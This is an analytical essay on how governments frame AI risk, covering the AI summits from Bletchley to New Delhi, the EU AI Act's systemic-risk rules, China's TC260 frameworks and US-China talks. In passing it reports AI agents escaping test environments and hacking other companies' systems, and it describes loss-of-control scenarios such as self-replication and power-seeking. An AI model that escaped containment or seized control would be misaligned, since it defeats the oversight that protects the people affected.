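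The label's effect on the press is easier to see. Within a few weeks, news agencies, business magazines and a Paraguayan newspaper were explaining effective altruism to readers who had probably never heard of it. Most described its origins in charity, its money and its ties to AI companies, which gave the public a fuller account of who funds AI safety than before. But these readers first encountered the movement as one side in a political fight, and they could learn why Trump hates it without learning whether AI is dangerous.

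The acronym TESCREAL spread much less widely. Those who used it that autumn included a student journalist, a researcher on reactionary politics, the makers of some leaflets in Seattle, and Torres. On 9 November, Torres (2026) argued in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* that the press was nevertheless starting to accept the idea. Torres cited a New York Times profile of Dario Amodei, which described his involvement in effective altruism and Rationalism and his excitement in 2007 over Ray Kurzweil's book on the singularity.

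Torres's heading says that the newspaper had called Amodei a "TESCREAList", but the passages Torres quotes only trace influences on him, as Gebru and Torres had done for others. The claim that those influences form a single worldview is Torres's. A week earlier, Torres had complained that many journalists knew little about that worldview. Torres was by then raising money for an institute to oppose the movement, and hoped that the Democrats' gains in the November elections would bring in legislators willing to listen. Comparing the monthly number of news articles that use the acronym with the number that mention only effective altruism would show which account journalists had adopted.

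## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The Trump administration had objected to talk of AI safety abroad long before the Pentagon posted about effective altruism. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to discuss AI safety. Paris was the third in a series of international AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul hosted the second in May 2024 and New Delhi the fourth in February 2026. Governments endorsed a declaration at each summit, and many took part in all four, so the declarations show how the dangers that governments agree to name change with the host.

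### What the governments signed

Britain called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit's purpose was to find next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models.

The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), although people often remember the summit as being about extinction. The governments began with AI in housing, jobs, health and justice, and listed fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among the matters that needed attention. They mentioned deceptive content before turning to frontier models, where they warned of deliberate misuse and of "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about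 cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The order is misleading, because nearly all the work they promised was on frontier models. They called the everyday harms "critically important" and welcomed other bodies' efforts to deal with them.

In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union (EU) described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). They referred to a "broad range of risks" without listing them. The next day, ministers promised to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", from current as well as frontier models, in a statement that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published. The most concrete result was still about safety. The governments agreed to launch an international network of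 safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

China did not sign the Seoul leaders' declaration, but this was not clearly a refusal. The signatories, ten countries and the EU, were the same governments that had met AI companies to discuss testing on the second day at Bletchley, which the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records. China had not been in that group either.

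The Paris text, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, puts access to AI first. The governments' other priorities included avoiding market concentration, preparing for changes in work, and making AI sustainable. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for progress on safety, but used the word "risks" only once, when discussing information integrity.

The New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The table lists the dangers or problems in the order governments raised them.

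| Summit | Dangers or problems named | Who endorsed the text | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Unfair or unaccountable use in daily life; deceptive content; misuse and loss of control of frontier models | 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, and the EU. New Zealand joined in 2024 | Nobody represented there refused |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | Unspecified risks; unequal access | 10 countries and the EU | China and most other Bletchley countries were outside the leaders' group |
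| Paris, February 2025 | Unequal access; market concentration; changes in work; environmental cost; damage to information | 58 countries, including China and India, the EU and the African Union Commission | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Unequal access; weak security; lack of skills; demand for energy | 90 countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No leading AI power |

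Eight countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) and the EU endorsed all four texts. Japan agreed to a warning of catastrophic harm in 2023 and to a declaration without the word "risk" in 2026. Its officials are unlikely to have stopped worrying about biological weapons in between. A signature shows what a government was willing to accept from that year's host, so it is poor evidence of what the government fears.

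### The complaint about Bletchley

Critics of the early summits thought Britain had put speculative disasters ahead of people AI was already hurting. Just before Bletchley, more than 100 trade unions, charities and researchers told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in a letter that he had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, made a similar point in London on the summit's first day. She asked whether it was not existential for a pensioner to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

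Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI later welcomed the Paris summit's shift away from the AI safety approach. But the title of their article, *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, shows that they wanted more from the summit.

The critics were right about Bletchley's agenda, but less so about its declaration, which covers bias and privacy before frontier models. The later summits offer a rough test of their claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. If it did, those harms should have received more attention as the talk faded. Some did in Paris, where governments took up work, the environment and market power, but in New Delhi governments wrote nothing about discrimination, privacy or human rights. Many other things changed between 2023 and 2026, but this suggests that a government that stops talking about catastrophe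 may turn to growth rather than present harms.

### Why "safety" left the title

The summit's name lost the word "safety" in Seoul, although people usually credit or blame Paris for the change. In May 2024, the governments in Seoul called their meeting the "AI Seoul Summit" and were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. This was almost six months before Donald Trump won the presidential election, so a shift in US policy can't explain the French title.

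France's industrial ambitions explain it better. In a background text for the summit, the Élysée (2025), the French president's office, described a strategy to attract investment to Europe and produce "tomorrow’s international artificial intelligence champions". The organisers hoped to make Europe a credible contender in an industry that the United States and China dominated, according to AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). President Emmanuel Macron advertised France's nuclear electricity to companies that run data centres, using the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a joke about Trump's enthusiasm for oil drilling.

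Safety remained on the programme. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists "trust in AI" as one of the summit's five themes, beside public interest AI, work, innovation and culture, and global governance. But the reason for wanting safety had changed. At Bletchley, governments had wanted it to prevent a disaster. Macron wanted to cut red tape, but he defended regulation on the grounds that people would otherwise reject AI as unreliable, Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.

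### Vance's speech

Vance set out four aims in his speech on 11 February. The United States would keep its AI the world's "gold standard" and be the supplier other countries chose. It would oppose excessive regulation, which he said could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". It would keep AI free of ideological bias and censorship. It would also make sure AI helped American workers instead of replacing them.

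Vance attacked European rules on online content and privacy, which he said burdened small firms, and warned other governments against "tightening the screws" on American companies. The transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), also contains his best-known line, that the future would be won by building power stations and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

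Vance argued against safety regulation by questioning the motives of the companies asking for it. He said they were very often the ones that already led the market, so politicians should ask whom the rules would benefit. Andreessen Horowitz and Garry Tan had said much the same about SB 1047. It is a sensible question to put to a lobbyist, but the answer doesn't establish whether an AI system could help someone make a weapon, which Vance never discussed.

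Vance thought the danger from AI came from hostile states and from regulators. He accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI to strengthen their militaries, spy on people and spread propaganda. He promised to stop adversaries from getting capabilities that "threaten all of our people", and told delegates that buying cheap technology from such governments meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Hallam took this as a veiled reference to China, whose company DeepSeek had just released a cheap model that shook the stock market.

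Supporters saw Vance's speech as a change of direction. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting European caution in favour of "permissionless innovation", meaning that inventors may proceed without asking first. But France had begun to change the agenda before Vance arrived, and Macron shared his enthusiasm for investment and power stations. They disagreed mainly over whether regulation builds a market or stifles it.

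### Two refusals

The United States declined to explain why it didn't sign, according to the Law Gazette, which judged that the Americans and the British had stayed out "apparently for contrary reasons". The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025) noted reports that Washington had questioned the wording, including the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". The New Delhi declaration, which the United States did endorse, is consistent with those reports. It contains neither "sustainable" nor "inclusive" and refers instead to "energy efficient" and "affordable" AI, though India may have had its own reasons for choosing those words.

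Britain's explanation for not signing the Paris text left people puzzled. Downing Street said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address "harder questions" about national security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). A spokesman denied that Britain was following the Americans. Five months later a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated these reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

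Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the UK government disagreed with in the declaration (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, BBC). The fact-checking charity Full Fact said in a press release that the refusal to sign damaged Britain's credibility (*UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, Full Fact, 2025).

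The British complaint has some substance, because governments at Bletchley had named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and the Paris text includes neither. According to a note on the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the statement is limited to civil uses of AI, as earlier summits were, so Britain could hardly object to that limit.

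Britain's published reasons for refusing to endorse the Paris text don't explain why it endorsed the New Delhi text a year later. The New Delhi text is no clearer about global governance and no tougher on national security. Its one short passage on security describes "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" as important and recommends voluntary measures by industry. The United States also endorsed it, so Britain made the same choice as the Americans both times. Two occasions aren't enough to prove that Britain was following the United States, and ministers may simply have decided that refusing in Paris had done them more harm than good.

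### What India put first

India's summit was the first of the series in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Its motto was a Sanskrit phrase that the organisers translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The declaration had seven themes. The first was "democratizing AI resources", which meant making computing, connections and models affordable to every country. The others were economic growth, security, science, social empowerment, skills and energy. The drafters saw exclusion from the technology as the main danger.

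Alongside the declaration, India announced company commitments on jobs and language. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that leading AI firms agreed to publish anonymous data on how people use their systems, so that researchers could study the effects on jobs and productivity. The firms also agreed to test their models better in neglected languages and cultures. This testing is also safety work, because a chatbot that gives sound medical advice in English but poor advice in Swahili is dangerous to a patient in Mombasa.

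These concerns were already present in the Bletchley declaration, which has a passage on closing the digital divide and which India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed. By 2026 the concerns carried more weight, and more African countries were there to press them. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley text, none the Seoul leaders' declaration, seven the Paris text and twelve the New Delhi text.

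India's emphasis also suited its government's interests. The electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. The conglomerate Reliance and its telecoms arm pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Group pledged another $100 billion by 2035. Some policymakers told Nolan that the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, offered other countries American technology as the foundation for building "sovereign AI capability", and rejected centralised global oversight. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure chip supplies.

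Many delegates worried about dependence. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, said that every government and hospital needed its own access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". Yoshua Bengio warned against a world in which two dominant countries each control a part. Delegates from rich and poor countries could share this fear, which has little to do with extinction. The governments left it out of the declaration too, calling for wider access to AI without mentioning who owned it.

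The declaration was already weak more than a week before the leaders gathered. On 10 February, officials in Brussels circulated a draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), that matches the final text almost word for word. Any hard bargaining happened before then, and the drafting was practically over when delegates met. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome.

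The New Delhi Declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It places no obligations on the governments that endorse it, which helps to explain why Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States all did. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsements on 21 February, and more came later.

### Two institutes change their names

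Three days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Sunak's government had created it at the time of the Bletchley summit to test advanced models. Kyle said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also gave it a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

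Much of the institute's work stayed the same, including its testing of companies' models and its research on loss of control. In July 2025 it announced a fund for alignment research. In her letter that same month, Twycross used the phrase "AI security" but never "AI safety".

In June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The centre remained part of the federal standards agency and kept its voluntary agreements with companies and its work on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Lutnick told it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard American companies against burdensome rules abroad. That September the centre published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

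Neither government dropped the idea that AI might cause mass casualties, and officials did not turn their attention to discrimination when they stopped saying "safety." In Britain, Kyle explicitly took bias off the list and kept biological weapons on it. The word "safety" had come to cover both mass casualties and concerns about bias and speech, so politicians who disliked the concerns about bias and speech could get rid of them by choosing a new word for the rest.

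### Industry, security and ideology

Industrial policy best explains the changes in the declarations. France and India both said they wanted investment, and both wrote texts in which the main problem was getting enough AI or sharing it fairly. The timing supports this for Paris, since France had chosen the summit's title before the Americans changed course. Britain had commercial hopes too. Sunak spoke at Bletchley of seizing the opportunities of AI (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak, 2023), and Twycross wanted Britain to remain a world leader in AI security. A country without the largest AI companies can still hope to become the place that tests their products.

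Security concerns explain why some risks stayed on the agenda. Cyberattacks and biological weapons were on the list at Bletchley and remained in the remits of both renamed institutes after governments changed in London and Washington. A defence ministry can worry about these threats without any view on superintelligence. Security concerns are a weaker explanation for Britain's refusal to sign in Paris, for the reasons given above.

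Ideology shows most clearly in the American position. Vance spoke at length about censorship and about image generators that had drawn George Washington as black, and Lutnick made a similar complaint when he renamed the institute. These complaints are about American politics, and a commercial interest in selling AI abroad doesn't require them. The influence of the TESCREAL movements is much harder to find. None of these officials justified a position by appealing to posthumans or the distant future. Longtermists may have helped put frontier AI on Britain's agenda in 2023, but we can't conclude that from the declaration alone, because its warnings about hacking and biotechnology would have made sense to people who had never heard of longtermism.

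Governments seldom admit to following an ally or pleasing an investor, so officials' stated reasons are limited evidence of their motives. Those reasons are still useful when a government acts against them, as Britain did in New Delhi.

The effect of the host also can't be separated from that of the date, because each country hosted only one of the four summits. The next summit, which Switzerland will hold in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, may help. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) gives its two priorities as AI as a source of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, so safety is a priority again, though listed second. Speaking in July 2026 for about 40 countries, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as the threats to recognise, according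 to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also announced the summit's dates there, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies.

In August the Swiss government chose Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to run the summit, with a budget of nearly 6 million francs (ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The host's original list covered surveillance, disinformation and access. If the Geneva declaration names loss of control, the events of that summer will probably have mattered more than that list. The United Arab Emirates, which has endorsed every summit text except the Seoul leaders' declaration, will host in 2028 (Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

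## What the European Union and China write down as AI risk

Laws and technical standards are better evidence than summit declarations of which dangers a government takes seriously. They cost companies money and take up officials' time, while a declaration requires almost nothing of a government. The European Union (EU) and China have both written long laws and standards on AI. These texts can also be used to test the TESCREAL explanation, since Brussels and Beijing are far from the Californian movements.

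### Products and rights in the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Officials modelled it on EU laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, under which a manufacturer must show that a product meets safety requirements before selling it. They added protection for fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

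A company's duties under the Act depend on what its AI system is for. The Act bans some uses outright, including scoring people on their social behaviour and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, inferring employees' emotions at work. It classes other uses as high-risk, including hiring, marking exams, credit scoring, policing and border control, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage the risks, check their data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must label it. The Act adds no new duties for spam filters.

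This design suits harms that AI already causes. Under the 2021 proposal, a company whose chatbot both screened job applications and ran code on the company's servers would have had strict duties for the screening and almost none for running the code.

### How catastrophic risk entered the Act

The proposal had no category for models that people can use for almost anything, so European legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, with heavier duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk". They defined this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could spread to whatever people build on them, and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

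The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, but may argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for instance because many businesses use it. Developers of models in the group must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Newsom's complaint about judging models by their size applies here too, though the European threshold is less rigid because it allows exceptions in both directions.

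People on both sides of the 2023 quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics wanted these models in the Act. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for it since 2021. In April 2023 Gebru and dozens of other researchers argued that if the Act left the models out, developers could push responsibility onto customers who couldn't inspect them. That June the European Parliament voted for obligations for "foundation models".

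The opposition was largely commercial. OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 against treating its models as high-risk. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France had a promising new company, Mistral, which a former digital minister was advising, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties, and the compromise reached in December kept them but exempted openly published models from some of them unless the models posed systemic risk.

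Independent experts wrote the details into a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Bengio chaired one of the groups that worked on its safety rules. Companies don't have to sign the code, but signing is the simplest way to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do must assess four risks for every model in the systemic group:

- **Weapons:** the model makes it easier to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
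- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model helps people carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The first draft of the code, in November 2024, put large-scale discrimination on the main list. The drafters made it optional the following March, and several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the final version. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

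Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start then too, but legislators postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest because companies had asked for more time and the technical standards they needed weren't ready. So the Commission can now act against a developer that neglects the risk of losing control of its models, while an applicant whom a hiring system rejects unfairly still has to rely on older laws. That outcome fits the distraction claim, though the reasons for the delay don't support it.

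### China's growing list

China's fullest official list of AI risks is in a guidance document that companies don't have to follow. Technical Committee 260, which writes many of the country's AI standards under the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has published a new edition every September since 2024.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divided risks into flaws in the technology and dangers in its use. Some entries would be familiar to European officials, such as biased training data, leaked personal information and systems that nobody can explain. Others are closer to the concerns of the Chinese state. The committee wrote that AI-generated content could threaten "ideological security" and that AI could serve "cognitive warfare", including interference in other countries' affairs. It accused "certain countries" of disrupting supplies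 of chips and software through export restrictions. It also expected AI to unsettle the traditional social order by changing views on employment, fertility and education.

The committee listed loss of control last, under "ethical risks". It described AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and attempts "to seize control from humans". It put the "innovative development of AI" ahead of preventing risks in its principles, although it called prevention the "starting point and ultimate goal".

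SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the 2025 edition added a third class of risks, those that arise when a whole society adopts AI, and sorted risks into five grades of severity. It covered falling demand for labour, strain on electricity, land and water, and users who become emotionally dependent on human-like software. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a sharper version of the control scenario, in which AI makes a sudden "leap" in intelligence and then starts competing with people for control.

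Loss of control also became more prominent in the document. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to a new appendix that begins with the need for humans to keep the final decision, and to proposals for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. They also warn about translation, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and a single heading can cover a runaway AI system, a hacked server and a banned political post.

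The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), followed on 14 September 2026, at the height of the American argument over Coxon's resignation. Its preface says that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether AI's speed and direction might exceed their control. Development remained the "first priority". Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said the main change was attention to AI agents, whose actions in cyberspace now have effects in the physical world. Under the new appendix on agents, according to OhmyNews' Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, each agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, get human approval for risky operations, and lose its credentials when it is retired.

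### Which entries become law

Listing a risk in the framework does not create a binding rule. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in the 2025 edition, but they judged that control over politically sensitive content had been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs playing a smaller part.

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, required output to reflect "core socialist values". Companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished writing the rules, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This is the clearest case of Chinese officials putting control ahead of development, and they did so because they were worried about speech.

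China's labelling rules followed in September 2025. Companies that generate text, images, sound or video must add a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about material that appears synthetic. The rules help people spot fraud and help the authorities trace rumours. EU law will also require AI-generated material to be detectable, though the EU and China worry about different people abusing it.

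China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The CAC's December 2025 draft covered software that imitates a personality and engages users emotionally. Companies would have had to watch for signs of dependence, remind people to take a break after two hours, and bring in a human if a user talked about suicide. The draft also prohibited content that endangered national security or spread rumours. A European parent might want most of the user protections and be alarmed by the content bans, but Chinese regulators put both in one policy.

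Binding rules on loss of control have been slower to develop. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, The Standard reports. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' bad behaviour, and said users should keep the final decision. Officials have also started drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety. In September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance against models that escape test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

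Keeping AI under control is compatible with censorship because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's. Both of these aims are harder to reconcile with development, as the treatment of open models shows. Chinese companies have built much of their reputation on models that anyone can download. In 2025 TC260 admitted that criminals could turn such models into malicious ones, but it called for little more than better assessment. Sheehan and Singer concluded that Beijing gave development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric.

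### What Chinese scientists have said

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have warned about extreme risks for years, in stronger words than their government. In July 2023 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. He had signed the pause letter and the extinction statement that spring. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University, signed the extinction statement too.

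In May 2024 Zhang, his Tsinghua colleague Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, co-wrote a paper in *Science* with Bengio, Hinton and others. They wrote that unchecked AI development could end in a large-scale loss of life and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. They wanted governments to be ready to license the most powerful systems and to halt development in response to worrying capabilities, a policy Beijing has not adopted.

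Scholars who interpret official documents have used similar language. According to Jiang, Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that the 2025 framework should guard against runaway risks to human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the framework protects humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability. Both commentaries appeared with the regulator's approval, so they are good evidence of what officials are willing to let people read but weaker evidence of what Hong and Wang would say in private.

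### The lists side by side

American federal policy provides a third list of AI risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk guidance. It also called for tests of whether powerful models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and for research on controlling AI systems. The table also includes what officials said to China in 2026.

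| Risk | European Union | China | US federal policy, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duties on hiring, credit and policing systems from December 2027 | Listed since 2024 | Officials want diversity out of the risk guidance |
| Political and false content | Labels for deepfakes; developers assess mass manipulation | "Ideological security" and cognitive warfare; binding rules on content and labels | "Ideological bias" in chatbots; censorship; Chinese propaganda |
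| Work | Rules for AI that hires or manages people | Falling demand for labour, spelled out in 2025 | Retraining for displaced workers |
| Energy | Developers record their models' energy use | Strain on electricity, land and water | Too little electricity for data centres |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Developers must assess them | Listed since 2024 | Voluntary tests by a federal centre |
| Loss of control | Developers must assess it | Listed since 2024; a compulsory standard for agents in draft | Research on control; talks with China about uncontrollable agents |
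| Dependence on rivals | Not treated as an AI risk in the Act | American export restrictions | Stolen technology and reliance on Chinese models |

The three governments agree most about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and much less about discrimination, which all their courts have dealt with for decades. Politics explains this pattern better than the size of the dangers does. No official defends a chatbot that helps terrorists, but the governments have very different ideas about what counts as unfair treatment.

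Some Chinese and American concerns mirror each other. TC260 warns about AI that spreads hostile ideas, and the Action Plan directed American officials to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could threaten Chinese infrastructure, while the US standards agency has published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek. OhmyNews contrasts an American fear of technology escaping human control with a Chinese fear of technology escaping the order of state and society. The length of the Chinese list fits this contrast, but the Action Plan's pages on bias and propaganda are also about social order.

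### Borrowed or worked out at home

A Chinese cybersecurity standard and the EU's code both include loss of control over AI as a risk, which suggests that the fear isn't confined to rationalists and longtermists. But agreement between governments, like agreement between experts, counts for little unless they reached it separately.

There is plenty of evidence of borrowing. The preamble to the AI Act refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed a few months before legislators finished the Act. China also signed the declaration, ten months before TC260 published its first framework.

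The concept seems to have been imported into China. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese literature, so its researchers had to start from general meanings of "control". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, said in its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) that it had drawn widely on international initiatives and other economies' experience. A Chinese translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been on sale since 2015.

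Scientists provided another route. In March 2024 Yao, Zhang and other Chinese researchers met Bengio, Hinton and Russell in Beijing, at one of a series of dialogues that Western AI safety organisations helped to arrange. They agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should copy itself without human approval or seek undue power. Six months later TC260 listed self-replication and power-seeking as risks. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, though the order of events doesn't prove that the committee took them from the meeting. TC260 also listed self-awareness, which was not among the red lines and isn't a standard part of the AI safety argument. It may have come from philosophy or from films.

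The evidence of independent judgement lies in what Chinese officials did with the idea. In 2021 a committee advising the science ministry published ethical norms under which people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and AI should always stay under human control. This was two years before the open letters, though Bostrom had already written on the subject. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, reached the possibility of an AI "Chernobyl" through "bottom-line thinking", a party doctrine of preparing for the worst case. Weng, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, recommended safety thresholds, planning for worst cases and backup systems that tolerate failure. An engineer who had read about the reactor might suggest the same measures without having heard of LessWrong.

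Chinese officials also haven't adopted the remedies usually proposed by people in California who fear AI. According to The Standard, they haven't proposed a pause or independent monitors inside AI companies, and have relied on developers' duties, state standards and outside testing. Chinese models have been involved in incidents too. In August 2026, British testers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got round the restrictions of their test environment.

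Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told The Standard that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. His organisation exists partly to encourage such agreement, so he is not neutral, but the texts support his claim.

The scenario was mostly borrowed, but Beijing largely made its own decision to take it seriously. Defenders of the TESCREAL account could say that ideologies spread this way, by losing their labels. If so, this one also lost nearly all its other ideas. TC260 wrote nothing about posthumans, settling other planets or vast numbers of future people, and it put its fears about AI next to export controls and fertility. A government that adopts one of a movement's arguments but none of its goals has probably judged the argument on its merits or found it useful. Comparing the committee's drafts,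 along with its members' accounts of what they were reading, could show which.

### "Super Intelligence" in Washington, "AI" in Beijing

The two governments had one earlier agreement to build on. In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay in control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a dialogue between their governments on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at the time that the dialogue was meant to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

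When Xi visited Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed that the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange by November, and that a separate channel would help calm serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and didn't explain which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to reveal.

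They also disagreed about what to call the subject. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. Washington announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", which Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* took as neither confirming nor denying Trump's account. Two days later the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

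Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that would far outdo people, but Trump uses it for all AI, including chatbots that write emails. A Chinese official who accepted the word might seem to concede that superhuman systems already exist or that Washington gets to name the field. The US and Chinese governments can report a runaway agent without defining the word exactly.

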